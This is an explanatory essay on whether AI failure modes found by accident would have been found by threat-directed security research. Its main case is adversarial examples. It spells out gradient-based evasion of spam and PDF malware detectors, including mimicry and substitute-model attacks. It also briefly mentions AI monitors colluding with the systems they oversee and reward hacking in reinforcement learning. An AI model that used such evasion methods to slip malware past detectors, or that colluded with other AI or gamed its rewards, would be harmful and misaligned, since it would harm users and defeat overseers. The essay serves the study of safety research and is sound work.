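# Would threat-directed research have found the AI failure modes that were discovered by accident?

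## The question and the kinds of research it compares

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour comes from numerical settings that a computer adjusts using example data, rather than from rules that a programmer writes. Because there are no such rules to check for weaknesses, people have to discover the weaknesses, either by looking for a particular danger or by accident while doing something else.

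Two groups found the same famous weakness at about the same time, one by accident and the other by studying attacks. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, reported that changes to a photograph too small for a person to notice could make an image-recognition network name the wrong object. According to Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, Christian Szegedy, then at Google, and his team wanted to see what image networks had learned, so they looked for the smallest change to a picture that would alter the network's answer. They expected the background or the shape of the object to change visibly, but it hardly changed. Battista Biggio and Fabio Roli belonged to the other group, a security group in Cagliari that had reached a similar result. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*,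 first published in 2013, studied how an attacker could get spam or a malicious file past an automatic detector. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, credits the two groups with discovering the underlying method independently.

In this case, people looking for a threat found roughly what people studying neural networks out of curiosity also found. It would be useful to know how general that is. If nobody had studied neural networks out of curiosity, would the people looking for dangers still have found the same weaknesses, and how much later?

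### Failure modes and the research that finds them

A *failure mode* is a repeatable way in which an AI system, or a method for checking it, goes wrong. A single odd answer from a chatbot does not qualify, but a recipe that produces odd answers on demand does. Nobody needs to have been harmed. *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* (2025) uses a stricter definition, counting only unintended, incorrect or unsafe behaviour that results in immediate technical harm. That makes sense for a study of people who build working software, but it would exclude Szegedy's altered photographs, which had harmed nobody when he found them.

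The definition includes methods for checking because a safety test can fail, as can the system it tests. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) applies the term to safety techniques and examines seven failure modes that many of them might share. One is collusion, where AI systems assigned to monitor others might cooperate with them to defeat the scheme. A shared weakness is worse than one confined to a single technique because a developer who combines several defences is relying on them not to fail together.

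*Threat-directed research* starts from a named harm or adversary and looks for ways the harm could happen or the adversary could attack. The model comes from computer security, where Biggio and Roli recommend that designers identify the relevant threats, simulate the attacks, devise countermeasures where needed, and repeat the process before releasing the system. They contrast this with reacting to attacks, where designers learn about each attack only after someone has used it, and illustrate the reactive approach with the history of spam. Filters learned to recognise suspicious words, so spammers misspelled them. In 2005 spammers began to put the message inside an attached image. Filter designers responded with fingerprints of known spam images and software that reads text in images, and spammers then added random noise to the images.

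Researchers who simulate an attacker must first describe one. In 2013, Biggio and colleagues specified what the attacker wants, knows and can change. The attacker wants a detector to label a malicious file as harmless, and may know the detector completely, or only its general type and which properties of a file it measures. The attacker can alter the submitted files but not the data used to train the detector, and cannot simply delete content from PDF files. With such a description, researchers can turn a vague worry into a search that a computer can carry out. But the description also determines in advance what counts as a result, so a weakness that serves no attacker anyone has described may attract no attention. NIST counted more than 11,000 papers on attacks against machine learning, and defences against them, posted online between 2021 and July 2024. Anyone who claims that threat-directed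 research would have missed something has to take that volume of work into account.

*Undirected study* aims to understand how neural networks work, with no particular harm in view. Research can be undirected even if its funders care about safety in general. For example, *Interpretability*, which Olah wrote for a 2021 call for proposals by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, asked for methods able to "discover unknown and unanticipated algorithms" inside networks, without prior assumptions about what those networks compute. Open Philanthropy hoped to make AI safer, but a researcher who follows that brief begins with no particular danger to look for.

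An *incidental discovery* is the first observation of a failure mode by a project that was not looking for a failure of that kind. The classification does not depend on who employed the researchers or how others later used the finding. Szegedy's project was looking for what networks had learned, so his discovery was incidental. The Cagliari group was looking for ways to evade detectors, so its discovery was threat-directed. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, describes the two pieces of work as concurrent, so each keeps its own label. Szegedy's finding later became a security problem, and by 2018 his co-author Ian Goodfellow was presenting it in a keynote lecture to a security workshop.

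### Three sources of incidental discoveries

Accidental discoveries come from undirected study, from safety research aimed at something else, and from ordinary engineering or use. Discoveries from these three sources support quite different conclusions, and not every one is evidence for curiosity-driven research.

Szegedy's finding is a clear example of an accidental discovery in undirected research. His team ran the search only because it wanted to know what image networks learn.

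Safety researchers also stumble on dangers other than the one they are studying. They found emergent misalignment this way, in which a model shows broadly harmful behaviour after further training on a narrow harmful task. Such a discovery is a reason to have safety researchers who notice anomalies and are free to follow them up. It provides very little evidence about the value of research that isn't aimed at any harm, because its discoverers were already working on harms.

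Engineers and users run into failures without doing research on them. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) collects cases in which AI systems surprised the experts who built them. Many involve reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which the system receives a numerical reward for success. If the designers specify the reward carelessly or leave a constraint unstated, training can produce a system that collects the reward without doing what they wanted. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review of the evidence on the risks of general-purpose AI, notes that unfamiliar inputs can also cause unexpected failures once a system is in use. Such failures would probably surface even if nobody funded undirected study, since people would keep building and using the systems. They are a reason to have good logging and prompt incident reporting.

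The separation matters because only discoveries that came out of undirected study are direct evidence for funding it. A long list of failures that nobody was looking for, most of them from engineering, would add almost nothing to the case for undirected study. Even discoveries that did come from such study support funding it only to the extent that threat-directed researchers would have missed the failure or found it too late to be useful.

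### How a neural network works, in brief

The cases turn on a small amount of machinery. A *neuron* in a neural network is a simple calculation. It takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a *weight*, adds up the results together with a constant, and passes the sum through a fixed function. In symbols,

a = φ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b),

where the x's are the inputs, the w's are the weights, b is the constant and φ is the fixed function. In the small network that Biggio and colleagues attacked, φ squeezes any sum into the range between 0 and 1. The result, a, is the neuron's *activation*.

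A *layer* is a set of neurons that work side by side, and its activations become the inputs of the next layer. In an image network, the first layer receives the brightness values of the pixels, and later layers respond to more complicated things. Olah gives the example of a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to wheels and feeds into a neuron in a later layer that responds to cars. The weights between them should be positive only towards the bottom of the car neuron's field of view, where cars have their wheels.

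The *activation vector* is the list of all the activations in one layer for one input. If the layer has 500 neurons, the list has 500 entries and can be treated as a point in a 500-dimensional space. In the same paper as the altered photographs, Szegedy and colleagues reported that they could find no distinction between individual neurons in the higher layers and random mixtures of those neurons. Researchers therefore often look for meaning in directions through the space rather than in individual neurons. A *feature* is a property of the input that a network represents, usually as one of these directions. A layer can store more features than it has dimensions, which is called *superposition*.

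*Training* sets the network's weights. The computer repeatedly runs the network on examples, measures the size of its errors, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce them. It works out each adjustment from the *gradient*, a list of numbers that gives how fast the output rises with each quantity that can be changed. For example, if a detector with two inputs computes the score g(x) = 3x₁ − x₂, its gradient with respect to the inputs is (3, −1). Raising x₁ by 0.1 adds 0.3 to the score, and lowering x₂ by 0.1 adds another 0.1. The arithmetic is longer for a network with many layers, but the computer can do it by working backwards from the output one layer at a time, which is called backpropagation.

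Training uses the gradient with respect to the weights. One can also hold the weights fixed and take the gradient with respect to the input, which shows how to change a picture to change the network's answer. In an OpenAI explainer on such attacks, the attacker starts with a picture of an airplane, finds which direction of change makes the label "cat" more probable, and changes the picture a little in that direction. The network then labels the airplane a cat. Anyone equipped to train a network has nearly everything this calculation needs. Szegedy's team and the Cagliari group both used gradients, so they differed in the question they were asking rather than in their tools.

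*Fine-tuning* is further training of an already trained model, usually on a much smaller set of examples and for a particular purpose. NIST observes that organisations increasingly build on models that others have trained, either using them unchanged or fine-tuning them on new data. A weakness in one widely used model can therefore reach many products.

*Interpretability* is the study of what goes on inside a trained network. Olah compares the weights to the low-level instructions of a compiled program, and the researcher's task to reverse engineering them into an algorithm a person can follow. In 2021 he estimated that about 30 per cent of the neurons were understood in InceptionV1, which was by far the closest thing to a fully understood network. *Red-teaming* is a deliberate attempt to make a system misbehave before somebody hostile does, so it is threat-directed almost by definition.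 Interpretability is threat-directed when a researcher searches a model for signs of deception, but not when they catalogue whatever the neurons respond to.

### Why the answer matters

If threat-directed researchers would soon have found all of these failures, undirected study adds little to safety by uncovering them, though it may be useful in other ways. If they would not, people can find some dangers only when they aren't looking for a particular threat, and a safety programme that studies only named threats will miss those dangers without realising it.

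Olah takes the second possibility seriously. He divides safety problems into known ones, which developers can easily anticipate or observe in a model's behaviour, and unknown ones, which nobody thought to test for. Testing deals well with known problems, but he sees much less of a plan for unknown ones and offers interpretability as part of one. His example is CLIP, a model that links images with text. Work on bias in machine learning had mostly concentrated on a few categories such as race and gender, but researchers who examined CLIP's neurons found some related to religion, age, pregnancy, disability and other personal attributes. One neuron that responded to Asian culture raised the probability of the phrase "I feel pressured".

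The example is suggestive but not conclusive. Olah was arguing for his own field in a document that invited people to apply for funding. Bias was also already a named harm in 2021, so a team that started from it could have added categories to its list and tested for them without examining the model's internals. But the team might not have thought to do so for years, which is the difficulty with every case of this kind.

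*The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) argues that testers overlook some failures because they assume a failure will be local, visible in the output and immediately obvious. Its examples are a system that seems competent while it gradually makes its users less sceptical, and one that stores something unsafe and carries it forward. This is a perspective piece and offers an argument rather than a measurement. It can also support the case for threat-directed research, because it names these overlooked failures as threats, apparently without waiting for an accident.

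Official advice leans towards work that starts from a named threat. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), as quoted by the IISD, a policy institute, highlights three practices for managing risk: threat modelling, capability evaluations and incident reporting. Threat modelling and evaluations for dangerous capabilities both start from a harm that somebody has already thought of, while incident reporting collects what goes wrong in use. Undirected study is not among the three. Leaving it out is reasonable only if people who search for named dangers can be relied on to find the unnamed ones in time.

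## What "would eventually have been found" means and how to judge it

Someone who wants a safety programme built only on named threats can say of any accidental discovery that threat-directed researchers would eventually have made it too. Stated that way, the claim is nearly impossible to test, because "eventually" sets no date and two people may have different discoveries in mind when they say "it". To test the claim on a real case, we have to specify how to describe the failure the researchers would have found, by what date they would have found it, and with how much effort.

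### Description, date and effort

Suppose a bank lets customers confirm payments by telephone, saying yes or no to a speech-recognition network. A linguist studying how such networks represent vowels notices that a hum too faint for people to hear makes the network record "no" as "yes". She tries the hum on networks from three other companies, and it works on those too.

In a version of the story without the linguist, the bank's security team worries about thieves who impersonate customers, so it plays recordings and synthetic voices down the line, and within a year it gets a false payment approved. The team has found the failure if we describe it broadly, as "sounds can trick the telephone line into approving a payment". It has not found the failure if we describe it narrowly, as "an inaudible hum turns no into yes, on many companies' networks". It may never find that one, because a thief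 with a copy of the customer's voice has no use for a hum. The bank would respond to its tests by checking that a live person is on the line, which would not stop the hum, because a live customer really is speaking, and saying no.

The answer depends on how broadly the failure is described, so someone can get a yes by describing it as "computers make mistakes" or a no by specifying the exact pitch of the hum. A fair description includes only the details that would change what a defender does. In the example, it can omit the pitch but has to include the facts that people cannot hear the hum and that it works on other networks.

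The date matters because a warning becomes less useful over time. The bank can replace the network if it learns about the hum two years before thieves do, but learning a month after them would mostly just explain its losses. Each case therefore needs a horizon, a date after which the finding would no longer have helped much.

People most often leave out the amount of effort. A security team with a hundred times the budget might try hums, whistles and birdsong. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, the sociologist Robert Merton (1963) identifies the same gap in claims about science generally. He points out that we usually know which scientists made a discovery but not how many others worked on the problem and failed. We therefore don't know how many scientists, or what level of ability, it takes to make a solution likely within a given time. He adds that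 if a funder cuts the number of grants on a problem to one or two, a discovery that looked inevitable may no longer be so.

To work out what one discovery changed, we should count only the effort that people were already putting into the threat at the time. A funder choosing between threat-directed and undirected research also needs to count the extra threat-directed work that the money for undirected research could have bought.

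### What to remove and what to keep

*On the Function and Nature of Historical Counterfactuals* (2024) defines a historical counterfactual as a conditional statement whose "if" part changes something in the past. Here the change removes the incidental discovery and whatever people built on it. Other science, the growth of computing power and the spread of AI products all stay as they were.

"Whatever people built on it" includes threat-directed research that the discovery itself prompted. The papers on attacks and defences that NIST counted all appeared years after Szegedy's altered photographs. Some of that work might not have been done without them, so we can't assume that all those researchers would have been working on the problem if he hadn't made the discovery.

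The exercise also has to assume that no other undirected project makes the same discovery. Otherwise a second linguist might come across the hum six months later, and the delay would measure how soon anyone would have found it rather than how soon people looking for threats would have.

A good reason to change as little as possible is that we can only use evidence from the actual world to judge a counterfactual if the imagined world is very like ours. Kinzel explains this in *State of the field*, a survey of the philosophical debate about whether science could have turned out differently. If a historian imagines that one paper was never written, most of what researchers wrote that year is still evidence about what they would have done next, but hardly any of it would be if she removed all curiosity-driven research on neural networks.

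But a small change has a drawback, because threat-directed researchers borrow tools. Suppose the bank's security team does find the hum after four years, using a program that plays the sounds to which each neuron responds most strongly, and that linguists wrote this program to understand vowels. The program did not depend on the original discovery, so it belongs in the counterfactual. Threat-directed researchers would then have found the hum, but they would have needed undirected study to do it. The case shows that one discovery was replaceable, but not that the kind of research behind it was. Ten more cases like it wouldn't show that either, since all ten might depend on borrowed tools. If researchers developed the tool because of the accidental discovery, the counterfactual has to exclude both.

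### A model of the delay

One can put rough numbers on the delay. Suppose that threat-directed researchers find the failure at a constant rate r per year, starting from the date of the actual discovery. With r = 0.5, the chance that they find it in any particular week is about 0.5/52, or 1 per cent, as long as they haven't found it already. The chance that it is still unfound after H years is

exp(−rH).

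The lead is the time by which the incidental discovery came first, counted only up to the horizon H because a longer lead would not help. Each moment before H adds to the lead only if the failure would still be unfound at that moment. Adding up those chances gives the expected lead:

∫₀ᴴ exp(−rt) dt = (1 − exp(−rH))/r.

Over a three-year horizon with r = 0.5, the chance that the failure is still unfound at the end is exp(−1.5), or 22 per cent, and the expected lead is (1 − 0.223)/0.5, or about 1.55 years. With r = 0.1, the chance rises to exp(−0.3), or 74 per cent, and the expected lead to about 2.6 years.

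Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* reviews several estimates of how often scientists duplicate one another's work. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 1.2 per cent said somebody had already beaten them to their current project. If they were on average halfway through, the risk for a whole project is about 2.5 per cent. A later study of structural biology found more than one team at work on 2.9 per cent of proteins. Clancy assumes that a project takes a year and that the chance of rediscovery is a constant 2 to 3 per cent a year. On those assumptions, if the original discoverers dropped their ideas, 54 to 67 per cent of the ideas would still be unpublished after twenty years. The last row of the table uses a yearly rate in the 2 to 3 per cent range.

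| Rate r per year | Unfound after 3 years | Expected lead, up to 3 years | Unfound after 10 years | Expected lead, up to 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 22% | 1.55 years | 1% | 2.0 years |
| 0.1 | 74% | 2.6 years | 37% | 6.3 years |
| 0.025 | 93% | 2.9 years | 78% | 8.8 years |

The right column to use depends on the harm. If the harm depends on whether the failure is known by a certain date, such as the launch of a product that can't be recalled, the chance that the failure is still unfound on that date matters most. If the harm builds up steadily until someone finds the failure, the lead matters more. Over three years the lead is not very sensitive to r, since it can't exceed three years.

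Important failures may well have higher rates of independent discovery than ordinary papers. Clancy concludes that independent discovery is relatively common for ideas that people know will be big, and much less common for the rest. This makes the higher rate hard to apply to incidental discoveries. Some turned out to be big, but their discoverers were not looking for them, and it is not obvious that anyone else knew there was something important to find.

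The model can also separate one project's contribution from that of undirected study as a whole, since a project can be quite replaceable even when undirected study is not. Suppose that threat-directed researchers would find a failure at a rate of 0.1 per year and other undirected projects would find it at a rate of 0.4. Without any undirected study, the expected delay, capped at three years, is 2.6 years. Without only the project that came first, it is 1.55 years, because everyone else has a combined rate of 0.5.

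A constant rate is a simplification. The rate could rise as tools improve and computing gets cheaper. In *Social change with respect to culture and original nature*, Ogburn (1923) compared the growth of invention to compound interest, since each invention adds to the stock from which people make the next. The rate could also jump when a product goes on sale and attackers gain a motive. Clancy notes that it could also fall if a field moves on without making the missed discovery.

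The discovery rate r is also never known, so the right method is to calculate the chance that the failure is still unfound at each possible rate, then average the results. If r is equally likely to be 0.5 or 0.1 per year, the chance after three years is 22 per cent at the higher rate and 74 per cent at the lower, which averages to 48 per cent. Using the average rate of 0.3 gives 41 per cent, which is too low.

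One case is not enough to determine r. Suppose a security team independently finds a failure exactly one year after the accidental discovery. A wait of about that length is roughly three times as probable if r is 0.5 as if r is 0.1, which is mild evidence for the higher rate. But it is almost as probable if r is 2, so it barely helps us tell an average wait of two years from one of six months. Usually we can't measure even one wait because, as Clancy observes, people who could make the discovery again tend to hear about it once it is public and stop looking.

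### Kinds of evidence, from strongest to weakest

The best evidence that threat-directed researchers would have found a failure is that some of them did find it without knowing about the accidental discovery, as the Cagliari group did in 2013. Similar coincidences in older science suggest that such cases might be expected.

The eighteenth-century chemist Henry Cavendish left many of his findings unpublished. According to *Classics in Historiography of Science*, other scientists later made the same discoveries without access to his work.

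In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed some 150 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently. Merton calls these *multiples*, and his *Singletons and multiples in scientific discovery* (1961) proposes that all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples, so a discovery that only one person makes is the exception that needs explaining. Brooke, a historian of science, summarises this view as saying that a discovery has a single author when news of it spreads before anyone else makes it. For example, if Darwin had not published the theory of natural selection, Wallace would have.

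Later writers have criticized how these coincidences were counted. INSEAD Knowledge's *Innovation Plucked from the Zeitgeist* reports that critics attacked the 1922 list for being vague about when two discoveries count as one, the problem of broad and narrow description discussed earlier. The article presents a newer dataset of 10,927 pairs of scientific papers, in which users choose how similar two papers must be to count as twins. Clancy objects that a list of coincidences shows only that they happen, since nobody has listed the discoveries without a twin. Coincidences are rare where researchers have something closer to a full count. Even if every dispute over who invented first that the US patent office decided between 1998 and 2014 was a true coincidence, coincidences would make up about 0.02 per cent of successful patent applications.

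Wars provide a rougher test, because they separate scientists who would otherwise read each other's work. During the First World War, the share of citations going to papers from the enemy side fell by 85 per cent, and the titles of papers on the two sides grew less alike each year. Clancy reports that during the Cold War the Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis was stuck on a problem for twenty years, despite asking everyone in America who might know the answer. Soviet mathematicians had already done a lot of work on problems of that kind. Able people can evidently miss a discovery for decades if they are interested in other things, and threat-directed and undirected researchers have different interests.

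*Multiple discoveries and the nature of scientific knowledge* (Measure for Measure, 2024) raises a further objection. Researchers who never communicate may still have learned from the same books, so it is unsurprising that they reach the same result. This is a serious problem for anyone arguing that science had to turn out as it did. It matters less here, because the counterfactual keeps the shared background and removes only the one discovery. Who made the second discovery matters more. If two linguists find the hum independently, we learn very little about whether the security team would have found it.

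Published predictions come next. If someone looking for threats described a failure in print before anyone saw it, the description can't be a product of hindsight. But people may write down a danger and never test for it, so a prediction doesn't show that anyone would have searched for the failure. A writer who lists fifty dangers will also be right about some of them, and a vague prediction matches a failure only in broad terms. A prediction is the strongest evidence when it is specific enough that a reader could have run the test.

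Surveys of expert surprise ask researchers to forecast a result before they see it, as one team did for emergent misalignment. This is better than asking them afterwards whether they were surprised. But testers can find failures they didn't expect, for example by running a thousand checks without expecting any particular one to fail. The questions can also hint at the result, because experts may guess that nobody would ask about a dull one.

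A near miss occurs when somebody makes the crucial observation but doesn't follow it up. Discovery may still be far off, as it was with argon. The biologist W. F. R. Weldon argued, in a lecture quoted in *Experimenting with the scientific past* (Radick, 2016), that chemists would have discovered the gas long before the 1890s if they had not disregarded a small bubble left over in one of Cavendish's experiments. They had the clue for about a century. A near miss is therefore evidence that people could have found something, but also that being able to find it was not enough.

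The weakest evidence is a reconstruction of the steps that a threat-directed team would have needed. The bank's team would have needed a reason to test sounds other than voices, a way to generate them, access to the network, a record of its answers, and the patience to investigate one odd result. If each step had an 80 per cent chance given the ones before it, the chance of completing all five was about 33 per cent. But the person listing the steps chooses how finely to divide them and already knows what was found. The list also leaves out other ways of making the same discovery, so the true chance may be higher. Reconstructions are still useful because they show which step is doubtful and where to look for better evidence.

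### Inevitable or contingent?

Philosophers of science have a version of this argument about science as a whole. Hacking (2000), in *How Inevitable Are the Results of Successful Science?*, asked whether any successful investigation of roughly the same subject would at least implicitly contain the same results, if those results are correct. *Inevitabilists* say yes, while *contingentists* think a different science could have been just as successful, such as a physics that never arrived at quarks. In Kinzel's account, Léna Soler adds that the two sides only really disagree if the alternative can't be reconciled with our science, and that their argument sooner or later becomes one about whether separate lines of research converge in the long run.

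The history of genetics has been used to argue both for and against the inevitability of scientific discoveries. In 1900 three botanists independently reported the patterns of inheritance that Gregor Mendel had published in the 1860s. The anthropologist Alfred Kroeber, whom Radick quotes, thought that without those three, six others would have announced the same principles within a year. Radick argues that the triumph of Mendel's ideas was not inevitable. Their leading critic, Weldon, was writing a book that treated a gene's effect as dependent on its surroundings. Radick suggests that biology might have developed differently if Weldon had not died of pneumonia in 1906, aged 46.

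Kroeber and Radick could both be largely right. Somebody would probably have noticed the patterns in peas before long, but scientists might not have built a whole science around them. Martin, a historian of science, argues that "contingency" covers separate ideas, which differ in what they take to be contingent and what they take it to depend on. An AI weakness, too, might be bound to be discovered eventually, while how researchers understand it depends on who finds it first. A security team might have classified the hum as fraud, whereas the linguist saw something about how networks represent speech.

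Inevitabilists and contingentists can both make empty claims, and so can people arguing about failure modes. In the seventeenth century the astronomer Ole Rømer calculated the speed of light at about 140,000 miles per second, well below the correct 186,000. An inevitabilist can say that Rømer would have got our answer if he had used our instruments and made no mistakes, but Hacking points out that this is close to a tautology. "The security team would have found the hum if it had tested for hums" has the same defect. The contingentist faces the demand to "put up or shut up" by producing the successful alternative science. Likewise, someone who says that threat-directed researchers would never have found a failure needs to explain what they would have been doing instead and why that work would have kept missing the failure.

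Kinzel concludes that no amount of historical evidence will convince a determined opponent on either side. The question about AI failures is easier than the one philosophers debate because it concerns a few years rather than the end of science, and because the two sides can agree on what they are looking for. It may also be possible to test by experiment. Radick and two colleagues tried to revive Weldon's defeated ideas about genetics by teaching a course based on them to about thirty humanities students, whom they compared with a similar number of biology students on a standard course. He admits that the groups differed in many other ways, including the number of lectures. Researchers could similarly give a security team an old neural network and a description of a threat, and measure how long the team took to find a known failure. The main difficulty would be recruiting capable people who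 hadn't already heard of the failure.

### Hindsight and missing cases

Hindsight bias is the tendency to think, once we know how something turned out, that we could have seen it coming. After the linguist publishes, the hum looks like an obvious thing to test, and a vague old warning about "unexpected sounds" reads like a prediction. Hindsight can also favour undirected study, if discoverers remember their work as more surprising than it was. *Negotiating History* (Bolinska and Martin, 2019) accepts that historical case studies are open to various biases but argues that other ways of gaining knowledge are too. One precaution is to use only documents from before the discovery to list what a threat-directed team would have tested, and then check whether the list includes the failure.

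Selection is harder to correct. A failure gets onto a list of accidental discoveries only if threat-directed researchers had not already found it, so the list over-represents failures that they are slow to find. Suppose that accidents uncover each failure at a rate of 0.2 a year, and that threat-directed researchers find half of all failures at a rate of 0.5 a year and the other half at 0.1. Accident comes first for 29 per cent of the easier failures, which is 0.2/(0.2 + 0.5), and for 67 per cent of the harder ones. The harder failures then make up 70 per cent of the list but only half of all failures. The list can still be used to estimate the delay for the failures on it, but treating those failures as typical would be badly misleading.

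Secrecy distorts the record in the other direction. A company's security team that finds a weakness in its own product may fix it and tell nobody, whereas academics usually publish. The encyclopedia article *Multiple discovery* mentions the term "nulltiples" for such hidden discoveries and cites a claim by a writer named Sommer that they often happen by luck during directed research. If he is right, some threat-directed teams have made accidental discoveries that are missing from the public record.

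Lists of known failures leave out the ones nobody has found. If threat-directed researchers and accidental discoverers would each find a particular failure at a rate of 0.01 a year, there is an 82 per cent chance that it is still unknown after ten years. There could be many such failures or hardly any, and we cannot tell which from the known cases. So even a complete history of the known failures would not show what share of all failures either group finds.

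## Adversarial examples and security research

When Szegedy's team published its altered photographs in December 2013, security researchers had been studying the deliberate evasion of classifiers for nine years. Their papers show what they had already found and what they planned to do next, so this case is the best available test of whether threat-directed research would have found the failure without the accidental discovery.

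### Evading linear spam filters

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) described spam filtering as a game between a filter and a spammer. The filter was a naive Bayes classifier, which scores each word by how much more often it appears in spam than in legitimate mail, and blocks a message if the total score is above a threshold. The spammer can rewrite the message but incurs a penalty for each change, because an advertisement that no longer describes the product won't sell it.

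The spammer wants the lowest-cost set of changes that brings the total down to the threshold. Suppose a message is 3 points over. Misspelling "free" removes 2 points at a cost of 1, adding "meeting" removes 1.5 points at a cost of 1, and leaving out the product's name removes 4 points at a cost of 5. The spammer should make the first two changes, which remove 3.5 points at a cost of 2, and send the message if getting through is worth more than 2. Dalvi and colleagues call the rewritten message the *minimum cost camouflage* and give an algorithm that approximates it to any desired accuracy. They also built a filter that anticipates such changes, and it greatly outperformed an ordinary filter in their experiments.

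Their spammer knew everything about the filter, which Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, thought unrealistic. They studied an attacker who has to find out how the filter works. Their attacker also pays for each change, and the total cost is

a(x) = Σ aᵢ |xᵢ − xᵢᵃ|,

where xᵃ is the message the spammer would ideally send, x is the message actually sent, and aᵢ is the cost of changing property i by one unit. In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, they examined one of the spammers' commonest tricks, which is to add words typical of legitimate mail.

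These attacks were easy to plan because the filters were linear. A linear classifier computes a weighted sum, so a given word moves the total by the same amount whatever else the message contains. An attacker can rank the words by weight and work down the list. According to Biggio and Roli, this weakness was well known before 2010, and researchers were already trying to counter it by training filters with more even weights, so that a spammer would have to change more words.

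### The belief that nonlinear classifiers resisted evasion

In a *nonlinear* classifier, the effect of one property depends on the others. Around 2010, many researchers hoped this would make evasion harder. The main example was the support vector machine, a classifier that separates two classes with as wide a margin as possible. Its linear form computes a weighted sum, as the spam filter does. A common nonlinear form, the RBF kernel version, compares each new item with stored examples and gives closer ones more weight.

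Šrndić and Laskov (2013), in *Detection of Malicious PDF Files Based on Hierarchical Document Structure*, used this nonlinear version to detect malicious PDF files from the way their parts are arranged. In a laboratory test, it caught 38,163 of 38,207 malicious files and raised 10 false alarms on about 90,000 harmless ones. They then attacked their own detector, assuming that the attacker knew it completely but could only add harmless content, because removing part of a malicious file might stop it from working. Biggio and Roli report that the most aggressive attack succeeded on only 0.025 per cent of the malicious files. Šrndić and Laskov said they had no rigorous explanation for "such a surprising robustness" but suspected that the classifier's nonlinear transformation was too hard to invert.

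Their own data suggested that the detector was less robust than this. In the first week of October 2012 it missed 37 per cent of the malicious files, mainly because it passed a batch of 1,842 files with identical structure, which somebody had apparently generated automatically with random variations. The detector represented them all as the same point, just on the benign side of its decision boundary. The batch got through even though nobody had aimed it at this detector, whereas a deliberate attack almost always failed. The detector classified such files correctly once they were in its training data.

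The belief in nonlinear classifiers did not last long. Šrndić and Laskov presented their result in February 2013, and later that year they co-wrote the Cagliari group's paper refuting it.

### Following the gradient

Biggio and Roli recall reading the 0.025 per cent result and asking what would happen if someone designed the attack for a nonlinear classifier. The earlier attack was in effect a test for linear classifiers, so its failure showed little about how well an attacker with a better method would do. Biggio and Roli realised that the gradient shows which properties of a file most affect the classifier's answer at any given point, so an attacker doesn't need to invert the transformation.

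Let g(x) be the detector's score for a file x, with positive scores meaning malicious. Starting from a malicious file x₀, the attacker solves

minimise g(x) subject to d(x, x₀) ≤ d_max,

where d measures how far the altered file is from the original and d_max is the largest change allowed. The computer finds the gradient of g, takes a small step in the direction that lowers the score fastest, and brings the file back within the limit if the step went too far. It repeats this until the score stops falling.

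For the nonlinear support vector machine, the score is

g(x) = Σ αᵢ yᵢ exp(−γ‖x − xᵢ‖²) + b.

The xᵢ are the stored examples, yᵢ is +1 for a malicious example and −1 for a legitimate one, and the positive numbers αᵢ come from training. The constant γ sets how quickly an example's influence fades with distance, and b is another constant. The gradient is

∇g(x) = −2γ Σ αᵢ yᵢ exp(−γ‖x − xᵢ‖²)(x − xᵢ).

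A step against this gradient moves the file away from nearby malicious examples and towards nearby legitimate ones. The formula fits on one line, and a computer can evaluate it almost instantly.

The attack has a weakness of its own. It can lead into a region with no training examples, where the score may be flat and the gradient no longer gives any useful direction. Biggio and colleagues therefore added a second term, which they call mimicry, and minimised

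F(x) = g(x) − (λ/n) Σ k((x − xᵢ)/h).

This sum runs over n known legitimate files. The function k is large when x is close to one of them, h determines what counts as close, and λ sets the term's weight. With λ above zero, the attack tends to produce files that resemble legitimate ones, though it usually needs more changes to do so.

They first demonstrated the attack on 28-by-28-pixel pictures of handwritten digits, using a linear support vector machine trained on 100 pictures to tell a 3 from a 7. They changed the pixels of a 3 by up to 5,000 grey levels in total, with each pixel ranging from 0 to 255. Without mimicry, the machine classified the final picture as a 7 although it looked little like one. With mimicry, the final picture looked like a mixture of the two digits.

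The main experiment used 500 malicious and 500 harmless PDF files. The detectors counted how often each of about 100 keywords occurred in a file, and the attacker could add up to 50 keywords but remove none. The linear support vector machine almost always failed after 5 to 10 additions. The nonlinear one took somewhat more additions to defeat. Neural networks at first seemed much more robust, because their scores were so flat far from the boundary that the attack often could not get started. Adding mimicry made the attack succeed far more often. Stopping after the first test would have repeated Šrndić and Laskov's mistake with a different classifier.

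In another version of the experiment, the attacker had no copy of the detector. The attacker collected 100 files, submitted them to the detector for labeling, and trained a substitute of the same type on those labels. Attacks designed against the substitute worked on the real detector almost as often as attacks designed with full knowledge of it.

*Looking at the bag is not enough to find the bomb* (2013), by Maiorca, Corona and Giacinto of the same team, showed that a different trick, "reverse mimicry", easily defeats PDF detectors that look only at a file's structure. In *Practical Evasion of a Learning-Based Classifier* (2014), Šrndić and Laskov attacked a PDF detector already in use. According to Biggio and Roli, they used the gradient method and found that nonlinear PDF detectors were vulnerable after all.

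### Small changes to photographs

Szegedy and colleagues approached the calculation from the other end. They chose a wrong answer and looked for the smallest change to the picture that would produce it. If x is the picture, r the change and l the wrong label, the problem is

minimise ‖r‖ subject to f(x + r) = l,

where f(x + r) is the network's answer and every pixel must stay between 0 and 1. Solving this exactly is hard, so they instead minimised

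c|r| + loss(x + r, l).

The loss is large when the network assigns label l a low probability, and c sets how heavily changes to the picture are penalised. If c is too high, the picture hardly changes and the network still gives the right answer. If c is too low, the answer changes, but the picture is altered more than necessary. The team therefore searched for a suitable c for each picture, using a standard gradient-based method for the minimisation.

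The search succeeded on every picture they tried and every network they studied, including AlexNet, the leading image network of 2012. Over 64 pictures, the root-mean-square change across the pixels averaged 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 1.7 grey levels out of 255. In the examples they printed, AlexNet classified every altered picture as an ostrich.

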